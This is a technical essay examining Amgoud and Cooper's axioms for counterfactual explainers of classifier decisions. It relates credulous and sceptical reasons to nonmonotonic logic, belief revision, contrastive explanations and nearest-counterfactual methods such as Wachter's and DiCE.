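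Amgoud and Cooper deny that Darwiche and Hirth's necessary reason is a counterfactual explanation. They describe it as the part common to all sets that guarantee the class, and object that this part can be empty and that removing it may not change the decision. However, Darwiche and Hirth call this common part a necessary reason only when it is also the sole sufficient reason.

Darwiche and Hirth give an example of how necessary literals interact. Their classifier is positive when Z = 1 and X = Y. For the instance where all three features are 1, the only sufficient reason is the whole instance, so every literal is necessary. Changing X alone or Y alone makes the output negative, but changing both leaves it positive. In Amgoud and Cooper's terms, {(X, 1)} and {(Y, 1)} are sceptical necessary reasons, but {(X, 1), (Y, 1)} is not.

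### Where "credulous" and "sceptical" come from

Amgoud and Cooper use "credulous" and "sceptical" without giving their history. Both are standard terms in nonmonotonic logic, the study of reasoning in which new information can make a person withdraw a conclusion. In the standard example, we infer that a bird called Tweety can fly because birds usually do, then withdraw that conclusion when we learn that she is a penguin. This cannot happen in classical logic, because whatever follows from some premises still follows when we add more.

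Sometimes two such rules of thumb conflict and neither has priority. The best-known case is the Nixon diamond, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001). Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually are not. Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican, so the two rules give opposite answers about whether he was a pacifist.

Default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980, makes the conflict precise. A default is a rule that applies when its precondition is known and nothing known contradicts its assumption. If we start from the two facts about Nixon and apply the rule about Quakers first, we conclude that he was a pacifist, which blocks the rule about Republicans. Applying the rule about Republicans first gives the opposite conclusion and blocks the rule about Quakers. Each order gives a consistent set of conclusions, which Reiter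 calls an extension.

A credulous reasoner accepts whatever belongs to at least one extension, and so accepts both "Nixon was a pacifist" and "Nixon was not a pacifist". A sceptical reasoner accepts only what belongs to every extension, and so accepts neither. Credulous conclusions may contradict one another, so it would be a mistake to believe them all at once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they are meant to give an overview of the possible conclusions, from which a person can choose. This is useful when the choice determines a course of action. Sceptical reasoning is better suited to deciding what to believe.

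Nonmonotonic logic has more than one kind of scepticism. *Diverging Approaches to Skeptical Inference in Non-monotonic Reasoning* (2024) uses the Nixon diamond to contrast a direct and an indirect approach. Logicians also disagree about whether to accept a conclusion that every extension supports, but through different arguments. Suppose Quakers tend to be doves, Republicans tend to be hawks, and both doves and hawks tend to be politically active. Both extensions then contain the conclusion that Nixon was politically active, but one reaches it through his being a dove and the other through his being a hawk.

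Amgoud and Cooper's sceptical reasons follow the permissive view in this dispute. For example, {mild} is a sceptical reason against the beach because no one goes there on a mild day, even though climbers go to the mountain and everyone else goes to the cinema.

### Where the analogy is loose

To apply the analogy to classifiers, we can treat the completions of E as the extensions and "the class is not κ(x)" as the conclusion. Sceptical reasons then fit their name, because the conclusion must hold in every completion. A credulous reason should need only one completion where the conclusion holds, and it should not matter which one.

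The actual definition is stricter because it tests only the completion that keeps x's other values. For x₃, {mild} is not a credulous reason, because the friend in x₃ likes reading and a mild day with a reader still leads to the cinema, although a mild day with a climber leads to the mountain. {climbing} is not a credulous reason either, although two of its three completions have a different class. Of the eight sets of new values for x₃, four are sceptical reasons, five are credulous reasons and seven have some completion that changes the class.

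The definition includes the phrase "for some instance y", but once E is given, only x↓E can be the witness. The choice of y therefore matters only when looking for a reason, not when checking one.

There is good reason to depart here from how logicians use "credulous". For the admitted applicant (1, 1, 1, 1), each of the fifteen non-empty sets of new literals has a completion that the college rejects, because the completion can always include failing the exam. Under the logicians' usage, {(F, 0)} would therefore be a reason against admission, which is absurd because having applied before can only help an applicant. Holding the other values fixed ensures that the literals in E bring about the change themselves.

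The name fits well in another respect, because credulous conclusions are individually acceptable but may not combine, as with {freezing} and {skiing} against the mountain for x₂. Two sceptical reasons do combine if they give no feature conflicting values, since either one alone guarantees that any instance containing it has a different class.

### Features in some or in every abductive explanation

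*Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) studies two notions that follow the original pattern more closely, because they are defined by membership in some or all of a collection of rival sets. The sets are the abductive explanations of a decision. A feature is *relevant* if it occurs in at least one of them, *necessary* if it occurs in every one, and *irrelevant* if it occurs in none. Relevance and necessity both come from earlier work on logic-based abduction.

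For the admitted applicant (1, 1, 1, 1), the exam is necessary, work experience and grades are relevant but not necessary, and whether this is a first application is irrelevant. The rejected applicant (0, 1, 0, 0) has two abductive explanations with no feature in common, so none of the four features is necessary, although all are relevant.

Credulous reasons can include irrelevant features, because they need not be minimal. For example, the set {(E, 0), (F, 0)} is a credulous reason against the admission of (1, 1, 1, 1), although F appears in no abductive explanation of that admission. A feature's presence in a credulous reason is therefore no evidence that it influenced the decision.

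Huang and colleagues need only one check to test whether a feature t is necessary. They fix every other feature at its value in x and check whether this guarantees the class. If it does, we can remove literals from this fixed set until we reach an abductive explanation, which will not contain t. If it doesn't, no subset of these literals guarantees the class either, so every abductive explanation contains t.

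When the check fails, some instance differs from x only on t and has another class. So t is necessary exactly when some credulous reason consists of a single new value for t. For example, both features of x₃ are necessary, and the corresponding credulous reasons are {hot} and {skiing}.

Relevance is harder to establish because it requires finding an abductive explanation that contains t among possibly very many explanations. Huang and colleagues use the fact that t is relevant if some set of x's literals includes t, guarantees the class, and stops guaranteeing it when t is removed. Every abductive explanation inside such a set must contain t. If one did not, removing t would leave that explanation intact, and the set would still guarantee the class.

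Their algorithm applies this to monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature's value never lowers the class. A solver proposes a set containing t, and the algorithm gives all the other features first their lowest values and then their highest. If the predicted class is the same both times, it is also the same for all values in between, so the set is sufficient. The algorithm then varies t along with the other features and repeats the comparison. If the set fails either test, the algorithm rules it out and the solver proposes another.

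One example classifier takes four binary features and outputs 1 if at least two of the first three are 1. When all four features are 1, the abductive explanations are the three pairs that can be formed from the first three features. Each of those features is relevant, but none is necessary. Any sufficient set that includes the fourth feature also includes two of the others and remains sufficient without the fourth, so the fourth feature is irrelevant.

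The search can still take a very long time. Huang and colleagues prove that deciding relevance is NP-hard for monotonic classifiers, even though a program can quickly check whether a given set is sufficient.

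## The axioms that single out the credulous family

Amgoud and Cooper derive the five types of reason from axioms for counterfactual explainers. An explainer is a function L that takes a classifier κ and an instance x and returns a possibly empty set of partial assignments. L(x) denotes this set when only one classifier is under discussion. An explainer satisfies an axiom only if the axiom's condition holds for every classifier and every instance.

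### The nine axioms

In the table, E is any explanation in L(x), and Core(c) is the set of literals that all instances of class c share. In the outing example, Core(beach) is {hot} and Core(cinema) is empty.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Every instance gets at least one explanation | L(x) ≠ ∅ |
| Non-Triviality | The empty set is never an explanation | ∅ ∉ L(x) |
| Equivalence | Instances of the same class get the same explanations | if κ(x) = κ(x′), then L(x) = L(x′) |
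| Feasibility | An explanation is part of the instance | E ⊆ x |
| Coreness | An explanation contains only core literals of the class | E ⊆ Core(κ(x)) |
| Sceptical Validity | Replacing exactly the literals in E changes the class, whatever the new values | κ(y) ≠ κ(x) whenever x \ y = E |
| Novelty | An explanation contains no literal of the instance | E ∩ x = ∅ |
| Strong Validity | Every instance that contains E has a different class | κ(y) ≠ κ(x) whenever E ⊆ y |
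| Weak Validity | Writing E over x changes the class | κ(x↓E) ≠ κ(x) |

Success, Non-Triviality and Coreness come from Amgoud and Ben-Naim's work on class explainers. That work also had a Feasibility axiom, but it only required a reason to be part of some instance of the class, whereas here the reason must be part of x itself.

Some of the axioms follow from others. Coreness implies Feasibility, because x is one of the instances that share the core literals. Strong Validity implies Weak Validity, because x↓E is an instance that contains E. Weak Validity implies Non-Triviality, because overwriting x with the empty set leaves x unchanged.

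### Novelty and Weak Validity

Let cSuf(x) be the set of credulous sufficient reasons against κ(x). Amgoud and Cooper prove that an explainer L satisfies Novelty and Weak Validity if and only if L(x) ⊆ cSuf(x) for every classifier and instance.

Novelty and Weak Validity restate the equivalent form of the definition, which requires that E contain only literals not in x and that writing E over x change the class. Therefore, if L satisfies both axioms, every E in L(x) is a credulous reason, with x↓E as its witness. Conversely, if L returns only credulous reasons, every E in L(x) is y \ x for some y with a different class. Then E contains no literal of x, so Novelty holds, and x↓E is y, so Weak Validity holds.

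Both axioms apply to each explanation separately, so an explainer that satisfies them would still satisfy them if it returned only some of its explanations, or none.

The theorem is more informative alongside its four counterparts, because together they show which axiom separates one type of reason from another.

| Everything the explainer returns is a … | Exactly when it satisfies | Can it also satisfy Success? |
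|---|---|---|
| global necessary reason | Coreness, Non-Triviality | no |
| sceptical necessary reason | Feasibility, Sceptical Validity | no |
| global sufficient reason | Strong Validity | yes |
| sceptical sufficient reason | Novelty, Strong Validity | no |
| credulous sufficient reason | Novelty, Weak Validity | yes |

The names are a trap here. Sceptical Validity belongs to the sceptical *necessary* reasons. What distinguishes sceptical from credulous *sufficient* reasons is Strong Validity.

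### The price of always having an answer

No explainer can satisfy Success, Novelty and Strong Validity together. In Amgoud and Cooper's counterexample, feature a takes the values 0 and 1, and feature b takes the values 0, 1 and 2. The classifier outputs 1 for the instance {(a, 0), (b, 1)} and 0 for the other five instances.

The instance {(a, 1), (b, 1)} has class 0. Strong Validity requires every instance that contains its explanation to have class 1. The only instance with that class is {(a, 0), (b, 1)}, and neither of its literals alone guarantees the class, so the explanation must contain both. But Novelty forbids (b, 1), because it is a literal of the instance being explained. Success requires an explanation to exist, so the three axioms cannot all hold.

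The instance does have a credulous reason, {(a, 0)}, which works because b is already 1. Two other instances are in the same position:

| Instance (a, b) | Class | Credulous reasons | Sceptical reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | {(a, 1)}, {(b, 0)}, {(b, 2)}, {(a, 1), (b, 0)}, {(a, 1), (b, 2)} | the same five |
| (0, 0) | 0 | {(b, 1)} | none |
| (0, 2) | 0 | {(b, 1)} | none |
| (1, 1) | 0 | {(a, 0)} | none |
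| (1, 0) | 0 | {(a, 0), (b, 1)} | the same one |
| (1, 2) | 0 | {(a, 0), (b, 1)} | the same one |

Any two of the three axioms are compatible. Without Success, an explainer can return sceptical reasons when they exist and nothing otherwise. Without Novelty, it can return global reasons, such as {(a, 0), (b, 1)} for all five instances of class 0. An explainer that always returns an answer containing only changes cannot satisfy Strong Validity. Weak Validity is the natural replacement, and with Novelty it gives credulous reasons.

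The result rules out a guarantee for all classifiers, but sceptical reasons may be enough for a particular one. In the outing example, every instance has at least one sceptical reason, because any cinema or mountain outing becomes a beach outing if the day is hot, and any beach outing becomes something else if it isn't.

Success and Novelty also conflict with Equivalence if the empty explanation is not allowed. Suppose there are two binary features and the class depends only on whether they are equal. Then (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same class, so by Equivalence they get the same explanations. By Novelty, an explanation for both can contain neither a 0 nor a 1, which leaves only the empty set. So for some classifiers, an explainer that always returns a credulous reason must give different explanations to instances of the same class.

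Feasibility also fails, because a non-empty explanation cannot both lie inside x and share nothing with it, and Coreness therefore fails as well. So an explainer that satisfies Success, Non-Triviality and Novelty must violate four of the nine axioms. The explainer that returns all credulous reasons satisfies the other five, which is the maximum for any explainer that satisfies those three.

Requiring old values instead rules out more axioms. An explainer that satisfies Success, Non-Triviality and Feasibility cannot satisfy any of the other six. Amgoud and Cooper give an example that uses the same witnesses as the credulous reasons but returns x \ y instead of y \ x. For x₃ (freezing, reading), it would return {reading}, whereas a credulous reason is {skiing}. The set {reading} identifies the feature to change but doesn't give a new value that works.

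### An axiom that holds because it has nothing to check

Amgoud and Cooper's comparison table marks credulous reasons as satisfying Sceptical Validity, one of the five axioms. This looks surprising, because they say the axiom ensures that an explanation "surely leads to a change in a decision", yet {skiing} is a credulous reason against the cinema for x₃ and some skiers still end up at the cinema.

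The condition concerns every instance y with x \ y = E. If E is a credulous reason, no such y exists, because x \ y contains only literals of x, whereas E is non-empty and contains none of them. The condition therefore holds vacuously.

Useless explanations also pass Sceptical Validity. For x₃, {climbing} contains only a new value and leaves the class at cinema, but it meets the axiom's condition because no y satisfies x₃ \ y = {climbing}. The axiom can rule out E only when E is part of x, as it does with {reading}.

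Amgoud and Cooper acknowledge in their appendix that the axiom holds here "in a trivial way". It also holds trivially for global and sceptical sufficient reasons, because these always contain at least one literal that x lacks. So in the Sceptical Validity row, only the ticks for necessary reasons are informative.

Vacuous truth also leads to a small mistake in the table. The table marks Coreness with a cross for explainers that return only credulous reasons, which would mean that none of them satisfies the axiom. The explainer that never returns anything does satisfy it, as the appendix states, so the entry should be the dash that the table uses for "some but not all".

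### Faithful rankings

An explainer that returns only credulous reasons may still return nothing. Amgoud and Cooper's second theorem adds the Success axiom and describes the remaining explainers as picking the best elements of a ranking.

Their rankings are preorders, which are relations ⪰ that are reflexive (E ⪰ E) and transitive (if E ⪰ E′ and E′ ⪰ E″, then E ⪰ E″). E ⪰ E′ means that E is at least as good as E′, and E is strictly better if E ⪰ E′ holds but E′ ⪰ E does not. Two elements can also be tied or incomparable. The top elements are those that no other element is strictly better than.

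A faithful ranking assigns to each pair of a classifier and an instance such a preorder on all partial assignments. The only condition is that every credulous reason against κ(x) is strictly better than every partial assignment that is not one. The theorem states that an explainer L satisfies Success, Novelty and Weak Validity if and only if there is a faithful ranking for which L(x) is always the set of top elements.

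Suppose first that L returns the top elements of a faithful ranking. Moving repeatedly from one partial assignment to a strictly better one never leads back to an earlier one. There are only finitely many partial assignments, so the process must stop at a top element, and Success holds. At least one credulous reason exists, and it is strictly better than anything that is not a credulous reason. All the top elements are therefore credulous reasons, and Novelty and Weak Validity follow from the first theorem.

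Conversely, suppose that L satisfies the three axioms. By the first theorem, L(x) contains only credulous reasons. Sort the partial assignments into three levels:

1. the credulous reasons in L(x)
2. all other credulous reasons
3. everything else

Let anything on a higher level be strictly better than anything on a lower one, and let everything on the same level tie. This ranking is a preorder, and it is faithful because the upper two levels contain exactly the credulous reasons. Success ensures that the top level is not empty, so L(x) is exactly the set of top elements. Amgoud and Cooper say in their proof only that a suitable ranking is possible, and the three levels give one.

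The first half of the proof needs the feature domains to be finite. Suppose income could be any real number, the bank approved every income above $35K, and the ranking preferred smaller raises. For any approved income, a lower one would also be approved, so there would be no best raise, and the explainer would return nothing.

### How little a faithful ranking excludes

The three-level construction works for any non-empty selection of credulous reasons. Instance x₃ has five credulous reasons, so there are 2<sup>5</sup> − 1 = 31 possible selections, and each is the top of some faithful ranking. For instance, an explainer may return only {mild, climbing} and ignore {hot} and {skiing}, which need a single change each. For all nine outings together, there are about 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> ways to choose, all of them faithful. The theorem is correct, but being the top of a faithful ranking means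 only that a set contains at least one credulous reason and no other elements besides credulous reasons.

The axioms also don't connect the rankings of different instances. Jackie failed the exam, has applied before and has work experience but poor grades. The axioms allow an explainer to tell her that she would have been admitted if she had passed the exam. Another applicant differs from her only in having good grades. The axioms allow the same explainer to tell this applicant that the college would have admitted a first-time applicant with a pass and no work experience. That is true, because these changes produce Susan's application, but two of the three are unnecessary.

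The ranking may also change with the classifier. Suppose an explainer returns {hot} for x₃, and someone then changes the outing classifier so that climbers go to the cinema on hot days. This removes {hot, climbing} from the credulous reasons for x₃ and leaves the other four. The explainer can now switch to {skiing}, although nothing about {hot} or {skiing} has changed.

### Faithful assignments in belief revision

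The word "faithful" also appears in a well-known theorem from Katsuno and Mendelzon's *Propositional Knowledge Base Revision and Minimal Change* (1992). The theorem is about belief revision, the study of how to change one's beliefs when new information may contradict them. Amgoud and Cooper do not cite it, but the comparison shows what their ranking lacks. In the theorem, a sentence φ represents a person's beliefs, a sentence α represents the new information, and φ∘α represents the revised beliefs. A world assigns true or false to every elementary statement, and the models of a sentence are the worlds in which it is true.

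A faithful assignment gives each sentence φ a total preorder that ranks all worlds by plausibility. The models of φ tie for first place, all other worlds rank below them, and logically equivalent sentences get the same preorder. Katsuno and Mendelzon prove that a revision operator ∘ satisfies their six postulates if and only if there is a faithful assignment such that, for every φ and α, the models of φ∘α are the most plausible models of α under φ's preorder.

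Here a single order has to produce the right result for every α. The last two of the six postulates enforce this. *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically* (Falakh, Rudolph and Sauerwald, 2021) combines them into one condition. Revising by "α and β" must give the same result as revising by α and then adding β, unless β contradicts the result of revising by α.

Suppose Ann thinks a colleague is in the office, then learns that he is at home, in a café or on a train, and concludes that he is at home. If she had instead learned that he was at home or in a café, she would have to reach the same conclusion, because ruling out the train, where she didn't think he was, gives her no reason to switch to the café.

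Without this condition, belief revision is about as permissive as Amgoud and Cooper's theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) sets out six basic postulates, which do not link different pieces of new information. When the new information α contradicts the old beliefs, these postulates allow the revised beliefs to have any non-empty set of α's models. According to the entry, the resulting selections can be "quite disorderly". Adam Grove showed in 1988 that with two supplementary postulates, the worlds form nested spheres around the current beliefs, and revision picks the models of α in the smallest sphere that contains any.

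The richer set of postulates also makes the order recoverable. According to *Characterization of Logic Program Revision as an Extension of Propositional Revision* (2015), each operator that satisfies Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates has a unique faithful assignment. It is unique because revising with an α that has exactly two models shows whether one is more plausible or they tie. An explainer, by contrast, makes only one choice for each classifier and instance, so the order below the top doesn't affect its output. If it returns only {mild, climbing} for x₃, the other four credulous reasons can be in any of 75 orders, counting ties.

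### An axiom that would constrain the ranking

Katsuno and Mendelzon's idea carries over to explainers if we treat x as the old beliefs and "the class is not κ(x)" as the new information. The models of this information are the witnesses, the instances with a different class. Revision then chooses the best witnesses in an order that depends on x alone, and the classifier determines only which witnesses are available. In Amgoud and Cooper's version, the order itself separates credulous reasons from everything else. It depends on the classifier, so it can change completely from one classifier to the next.

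A corresponding axiom for explainers would compare two classifiers, κ and κ′. Suppose every credulous reason against κ′(x) is also one against κ(x), and some of the reasons L returns under κ are still credulous reasons under κ′. Then L must return exactly those reasons under κ′. This would forbid the switch from {hot} to {skiing}. For binary features, instances are the same as Katsuno and Mendelzon's worlds, and every non-empty set of instances that excludes x is the set of witnesses for some classifier. Together with Success, Novelty and Weak Validity, this axiom would therefore force the explainer to use one total preorder per instance for all classifiers.

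That conclusion depends on allowing all classifiers. Falakh and colleagues note that in some less expressive logics, such as propositional Horn logic, an operator can satisfy all the postulates even though no transitive order represents it. Such an operator might rank one world above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. The same could happen with an explainer for a narrow kind of classifier, if the sets of witnesses that would reveal the cycle never occur.

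Even the stronger axiom would leave much about an explainer's answers undetermined. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) notes that the standard revision postulates allow a range of results rather than determining a unique one. The postulates also don't restrict how the orders for two non-equivalent sets of beliefs relate to each other. An explainer could therefore satisfy the new axiom and still give Jackie and her neighbour with better grades such different answers. Preventing this requires a standard that applies to all instances alike, such as a preference for fewer changes or a single measure of distance.

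## Contrastive explanations and nearest counterfactuals as members of the family

Of an instance's many credulous reasons, explanation methods select those that describe small changes. Some methods measure the size of a change by how many features change, while others measure it by how far the values move, and the two measures often lead to different explanations.

### Contrastive explanations

Tim Miller, who surveyed what the social sciences know about explanation, observed that people rarely want to know only why an event P happened. They ask "why event P happened instead of some event Q". Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again*, quote this remark and turn the question into a logical definition. Let S be a set of features. S is a weak contrastive explanation of the class of x if

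κ(y) ≠ κ(x) for some instance y that agrees with x on every feature outside S.

A weak contrastive explanation S is a contrastive explanation if no proper subset of S is also a weak contrastive explanation. The admitted applicant (1, 1, 1, 1) has two contrastive explanations. One is the exam, and the other is work experience together with grades. The exam together with whether this is a first application is only a weak contrastive explanation, because the exam alone is enough.

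Because the features in S may change but don't have to, adding a feature to a weak contrastive explanation always gives another weak contrastive explanation. The deletion method for abductive explanations therefore has a counterpart here. In *On the Tractability of Explaining Decisions of Classifiers*, Cooper and Marques-Silva (2021) start with all features free to change and drop each one if the class can still change with that feature fixed. For the rejected applicant (0, 1, 0, 0), who failed the exam and is applying for the first time without work experience or good grades, the method runs as follows.

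| Feature tested | Features still free | Applicant with "admit" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | F, W, G | none | keep |
| F | E, W, G | (1, 1, 1, 1) | drop |
| W | E, G | (1, 1, 0, 1) | drop |
| G | E | none | keep |

The result is {E, G}, the exam and the grades, and the witness (1, 1, 0, 1) is Susan. Other orders give {E, F} or {E, W}. One pass is enough, even for the odd-or-even classifier, on which one-at-a-time checks of credulous reasons fail. When all three of its features are free, changing just one is still allowed.

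A decision can have many contrastive explanations. Cooper and Marques-Silva use the example of an election in which each vote is a feature. With 21 voters and two candidates, a candidate with nine votes needs two more, so each of the 66 pairs of voters who voted against that candidate is a contrastive explanation of the defeat. Decisions by real classifiers can have fewer. Ignatiev and colleagues computed all contrastive explanations for 17,811 decisions by tree ensembles on six datasets. The average number per decision ranged from 2.0 for online loans to 66.8 for German credit data, and the average size ranged from 1.4 to 3.6 features.

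### Features, old values and new values

Cooper and Marques-Silva write a contrastive explanation as a set of features. Ignatiev and colleagues write it as a set of the instance's own literals, the ones that would have to go. These two forms contain the same information, since anyone who knows x can look up the old values. A third form gives the new values instead. For x₃, a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, the forms are:

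| Form | Change of activity | Change of temperature | Credulous reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | {activity} | {temperature} | no |
| Old values, x \ y | {reading} | {freezing} | no |
| New values, y \ x | {skiing} | {hot} | yes |

A set of features contains no values, so it cannot be used to overwrite the values in x. Overwriting x with values it already has leaves it unchanged.

Every contrastive explanation becomes a credulous reason when its features are given suitable new values. Suppose S is a contrastive explanation with witness y. Then y differs from x on every feature in S, because otherwise the features on which they differ would form a smaller contrastive explanation. The difference y \ x therefore gives one new value for each feature in S, and it is a credulous reason because y has a different class from x.

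The same set of features can lead to several credulous reasons. On a hot day with a climber (x₁), the only contrastive explanation for the beach is {temperature}. To find a targeted explanation, Ignatiev and colleagues free all the features, require one particular class, and restore the features' original values one at a time as long as that class stays possible. For x₁ this gives {temperature} whether the target is the mountain or the cinema. The two answers differ only in the new temperature, which is mild for the mountain and freezing for the cinema.

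Amgoud and Cooper classify the old-value form as a kind of necessary reason that violates Sceptical Validity. For x₃, {reading} is such a reason because replacing it with skiing would change the class, even though replacing it with climbing would not. They conclude that such reasons "are of no use to a human user" except when all features are binary or when the class has core literals, which all its instances share.

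When a feature is binary, its old value is enough to identify the new one. In an example from *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems*, a bank accepts applicants who are employed and either are male or own property. It rejects Alice, an employed woman who rents her home, and one contrastive explanation is "not male". This is her old value, and the only value it could change to is "male".

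The exception for core literals is too broad. It holds for reasons made up of core literals, but not for every reason concerning a class that has core literals. If the outing classifier sent skiers to the cinema even on hot days, hot would still be a core literal of the beach, because every trip to the beach would still be on a hot day. But {climbing} would now be a contrastive explanation for x₁, since skiing would change the class and reading would not.

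A contrastive explanation can be useful even if it lists only the features to change and not their new values. Ignatiev and colleagues trained a tree ensemble to tell real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. Each image had 784 pixels with 16 possible shades. For one real image of a 6, they computed 2,000 contrastive explanations and mapped the pixels involved, without the new shades. Pixels at the edge of the image belonged to very small explanations. Some of the generated images had stray grey pixels there, and the classifier had learned to rely on this defect. A developer can learn that from the features alone, but a loan applicant also needs to know the new values.

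One formulation in *Why this and not that?* (2025) divides an explanation into an actual part, a replacement for it, and a part that stays the same. Together with the shared part, the actual part guarantees the actual outcome and the replacement guarantees the alternative. For x₃ and the mountain, the actual part could be reading, the replacement skiing, and the shared part freezing. Skiing is the credulous reason, and freezing is the background condition that a credulous reason leaves out.

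### Fewest features and fewest changes

To bring contrastive explanations into their framework, Amgoud and Cooper define an explainer that returns partial assignments instead of features. It returns E if

κ(x↓E) ≠ κ(x), and no E′ with κ(x↓E′) ≠ κ(x) uses a proper subset of E's features.

Minimality ensures that E contains only new values, though the definition doesn't say so. If E contained a literal of x, dropping it would leave x↓E unchanged and give a set with fewer features. Since E shares no literal with x and changes the class, it is a credulous reason.

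In the faithful ranking for this explainer, a credulous reason E is at least as good as another, E′, if every feature in E also occurs in E′. Many pairs, such as {hot} and {skiing} for x₃, are incomparable. The explainer returns both reasons in such a pair if no other reason is better than either.

Another explainer, which Amgoud and Cooper take from a survey by Riccardo Guidotti, returns the sets with the fewest literals that change the class. Old literals would only make a set larger, so this explainer also returns only credulous reasons. It ranks sets by size, so any two are comparable. For the applicant (1, 1, 1, 1), the inclusion-based explainer returns both {(E, 0)} and {(W, 0), (G, 0)}. The explainer that counts literals returns only {(E, 0)}, since failing the exam is one change and losing both other qualifications is two.

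Amgoud and Cooper's worked example for the inclusion-based explainer contains the same mistake in both the February 2026 preprint and the version published at the AAMAS conference in May.

| Instance | Reasons as printed | Reasons by the definition |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ (hot, climbing) | {mild}, {freezing} | {mild}, {freezing} |
| x₂ (mild, climbing) | {hot}, {reading} | {hot}, {freezing}, {reading}, {skiing} |
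| x₃ (freezing, reading) | {hot} | {hot}, {skiing} |

Any single change to x₂ gives a decision other than the mountain, so all four possible changes belong in its row. For x₃, {skiing} changes only the activity and {hot} changes only the temperature, so neither can exclude the other. The printed lists contain exactly the sceptical reasons with one literal, which may explain the mistake. The theorems don't depend on this mistake. Amgoud and Cooper also say that the explainer that counts literals gives the same results for these three instances, which also holds for the corrected lists.

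Neither explainer returns {mild, climbing} for x₃, although neither literal is superfluous. The inclusion-based explainer compares the sets of changed features, and {hot} changes only one of the two features that the pair changes. A contrastive explanation with new values must therefore meet a stricter condition than being a credulous reason from which we cannot drop a literal. With binary features the two coincide, because each feature has only one new value.

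### Nearest counterfactuals

Many methods give more weight to how far feature values move than to how many features change. Given a distance d between instances, Amgoud and Cooper's distance explainer returns E if x↓E has a different class from x and no other partial assignment produces a different class at a smaller distance from x. The corresponding ranking orders credulous reasons by the distance between x↓E and x, and assigns everything else an infinite distance.

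A common type of distance adds up the differences on each feature. Suppose mild is 3 from both freezing and hot, freezing is 6 from hot, and reading is 1 from climbing and 5 from skiing. The distances of the credulous reasons for x₃ are then 4 for {mild, climbing}, 5 for {skiing}, 6 for {hot}, 7 for {hot, climbing} and 11 for {hot, skiing}. The nearest reason changes both features, because the changes to mild and climbing add up to less than the single change to skiing or to hot.

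If every change adds to the distance, a nearest reason has no superfluous literals, because removing them would give a nearer reason. It can still change more features than some other reason does, as the example shows.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, show how much the nearest counterfactual depends on the choice of distance. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades. One student had a previous grade average of 3.1, an entrance test score of 39 and a predicted result slightly above average, and they asked what would have made the prediction exactly average. Under the ordinary squared distance, the nearest counterfactual had a grade average of 1.5 and a test score of 38.4. This distance treats one grade point like one test point, although grades vary over a much narrower range. Their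 preferred distance divides each difference by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies, and adds up the results. Under this distance, the grade average stayed at 3.1 and the test score fell to 34.

Amgoud and Cooper's last explainer accepts any E that changes the class at a distance below a threshold τ. They use it to model a tradition that goes back to David Lewis's 1973 book on counterfactuals, in which the imagined change must be small. The four explainers give these results for x₃:

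| Explainer | What it returns | Reasons for x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | reasons whose features cannot be reduced | {hot}, {skiing} |
| Number of changes | reasons with the fewest literals | {hot}, {skiing} |
| Distance | the nearest reasons | {mild, climbing} |
| Threshold, τ = 5.5 | all reasons nearer than τ | {mild, climbing}, {skiing} |

The last two rows assume a condition that is missing from both versions of Amgoud and Cooper's definitions. In their example for x₁, mild is nearer to hot than freezing is, and they say that the distance explainer returns only {mild}. But {mild, climbing} also turns x₁ into x₂, because the friend in x₁ already likes climbing. The distance is the same, so the definition also admits this set, even though it isn't a credulous reason. With twenty features and a single change, 2<sup>19</sup> = 524,288 sets would all count as the nearest explanation.

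The ranking doesn't have this problem, because it puts any set that shares a literal with x at an infinite distance. So the definition and the ranking disagree, and the theorem that they give the same explanations is false as stated. Its proof, in the appendix of Amgoud and Cooper's preprint, assumes that the explanations contain only new values. Adding E ∩ x = ∅ to the definitions of the distance and threshold explainers fixes both.

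The Hamming distance between two instances is the number of features on which they differ. Using it in the distance explainer gives the explainer that counts literals, but only with the extra condition, because without it, adding old literals to a set increases the set's size but not its distance.

### Do existing methods belong to the family?

Amgoud and Cooper cite ten works on local counterfactuals and state that all of them generate credulous reasons. They also say that nine of the ten fit the definition of a distance explainer, which is a stronger claim because a method can return credulous reasons without returning the nearest ones.

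Wachter and colleagues describe a counterfactual as a case where certain variables have other values and all the rest stay constant. This is x↓E in words, and the explanations they give to users mention only the altered values. Whether the class changes is less certain. Their method looks for an input x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where f(x′) is the model's score for x′, y′ is the desired score and λ sets how heavily a missed target counts. Missing the target carries a penalty, but nothing forbids it. Take a model with one feature, whose score equals the feature's value. Let the current value be 0 and the target 1, and measure distance by the size of the change. For λ above 1/2 the minimum is at x′ = 1 − 1/(2λ), which is 0.95 for λ = 10 and below 1 for every finite λ. If approval requires a score of 1, the suggested change always falls just short.

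Wachter and colleagues raise λ until the result is close enough to the target. In their diabetes example, they ask what would give a patient a risk score of 0.5, and the printed answers give 0.51. If 0.5 were the boundary between high and low risk, a patient who started above it would still be high risk. The method therefore returns only credulous reasons if someone checks that the class has changed and discards the failures. Setting the target safely beyond the boundary makes such failures less likely.

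The method also doesn't fit the definition of a distance explainer. It runs the search from several random starting points, and Wachter and colleagues suggest offering the different solutions as a set of explanations. They argue that several "close possible worlds" may help a person more than the single closest one. All solutions that pass the check are credulous reasons, but most need not be nearest.

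The same is true of DiCE (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2020), which searches for a set of counterfactuals and favours those that are near x and differ from one another. For x₃ it might select {skiing} and {hot}, which change different features, even if {mild, climbing} is nearer. This selection stays within the family as long as each member changes the class. A ranking by distance cannot produce it, because the value of each explanation depends on which others are selected with it. The representation theorem still guarantees that some faithful ranking has these two sets at the top, but we can construct that ranking only after DiCE has selected them.

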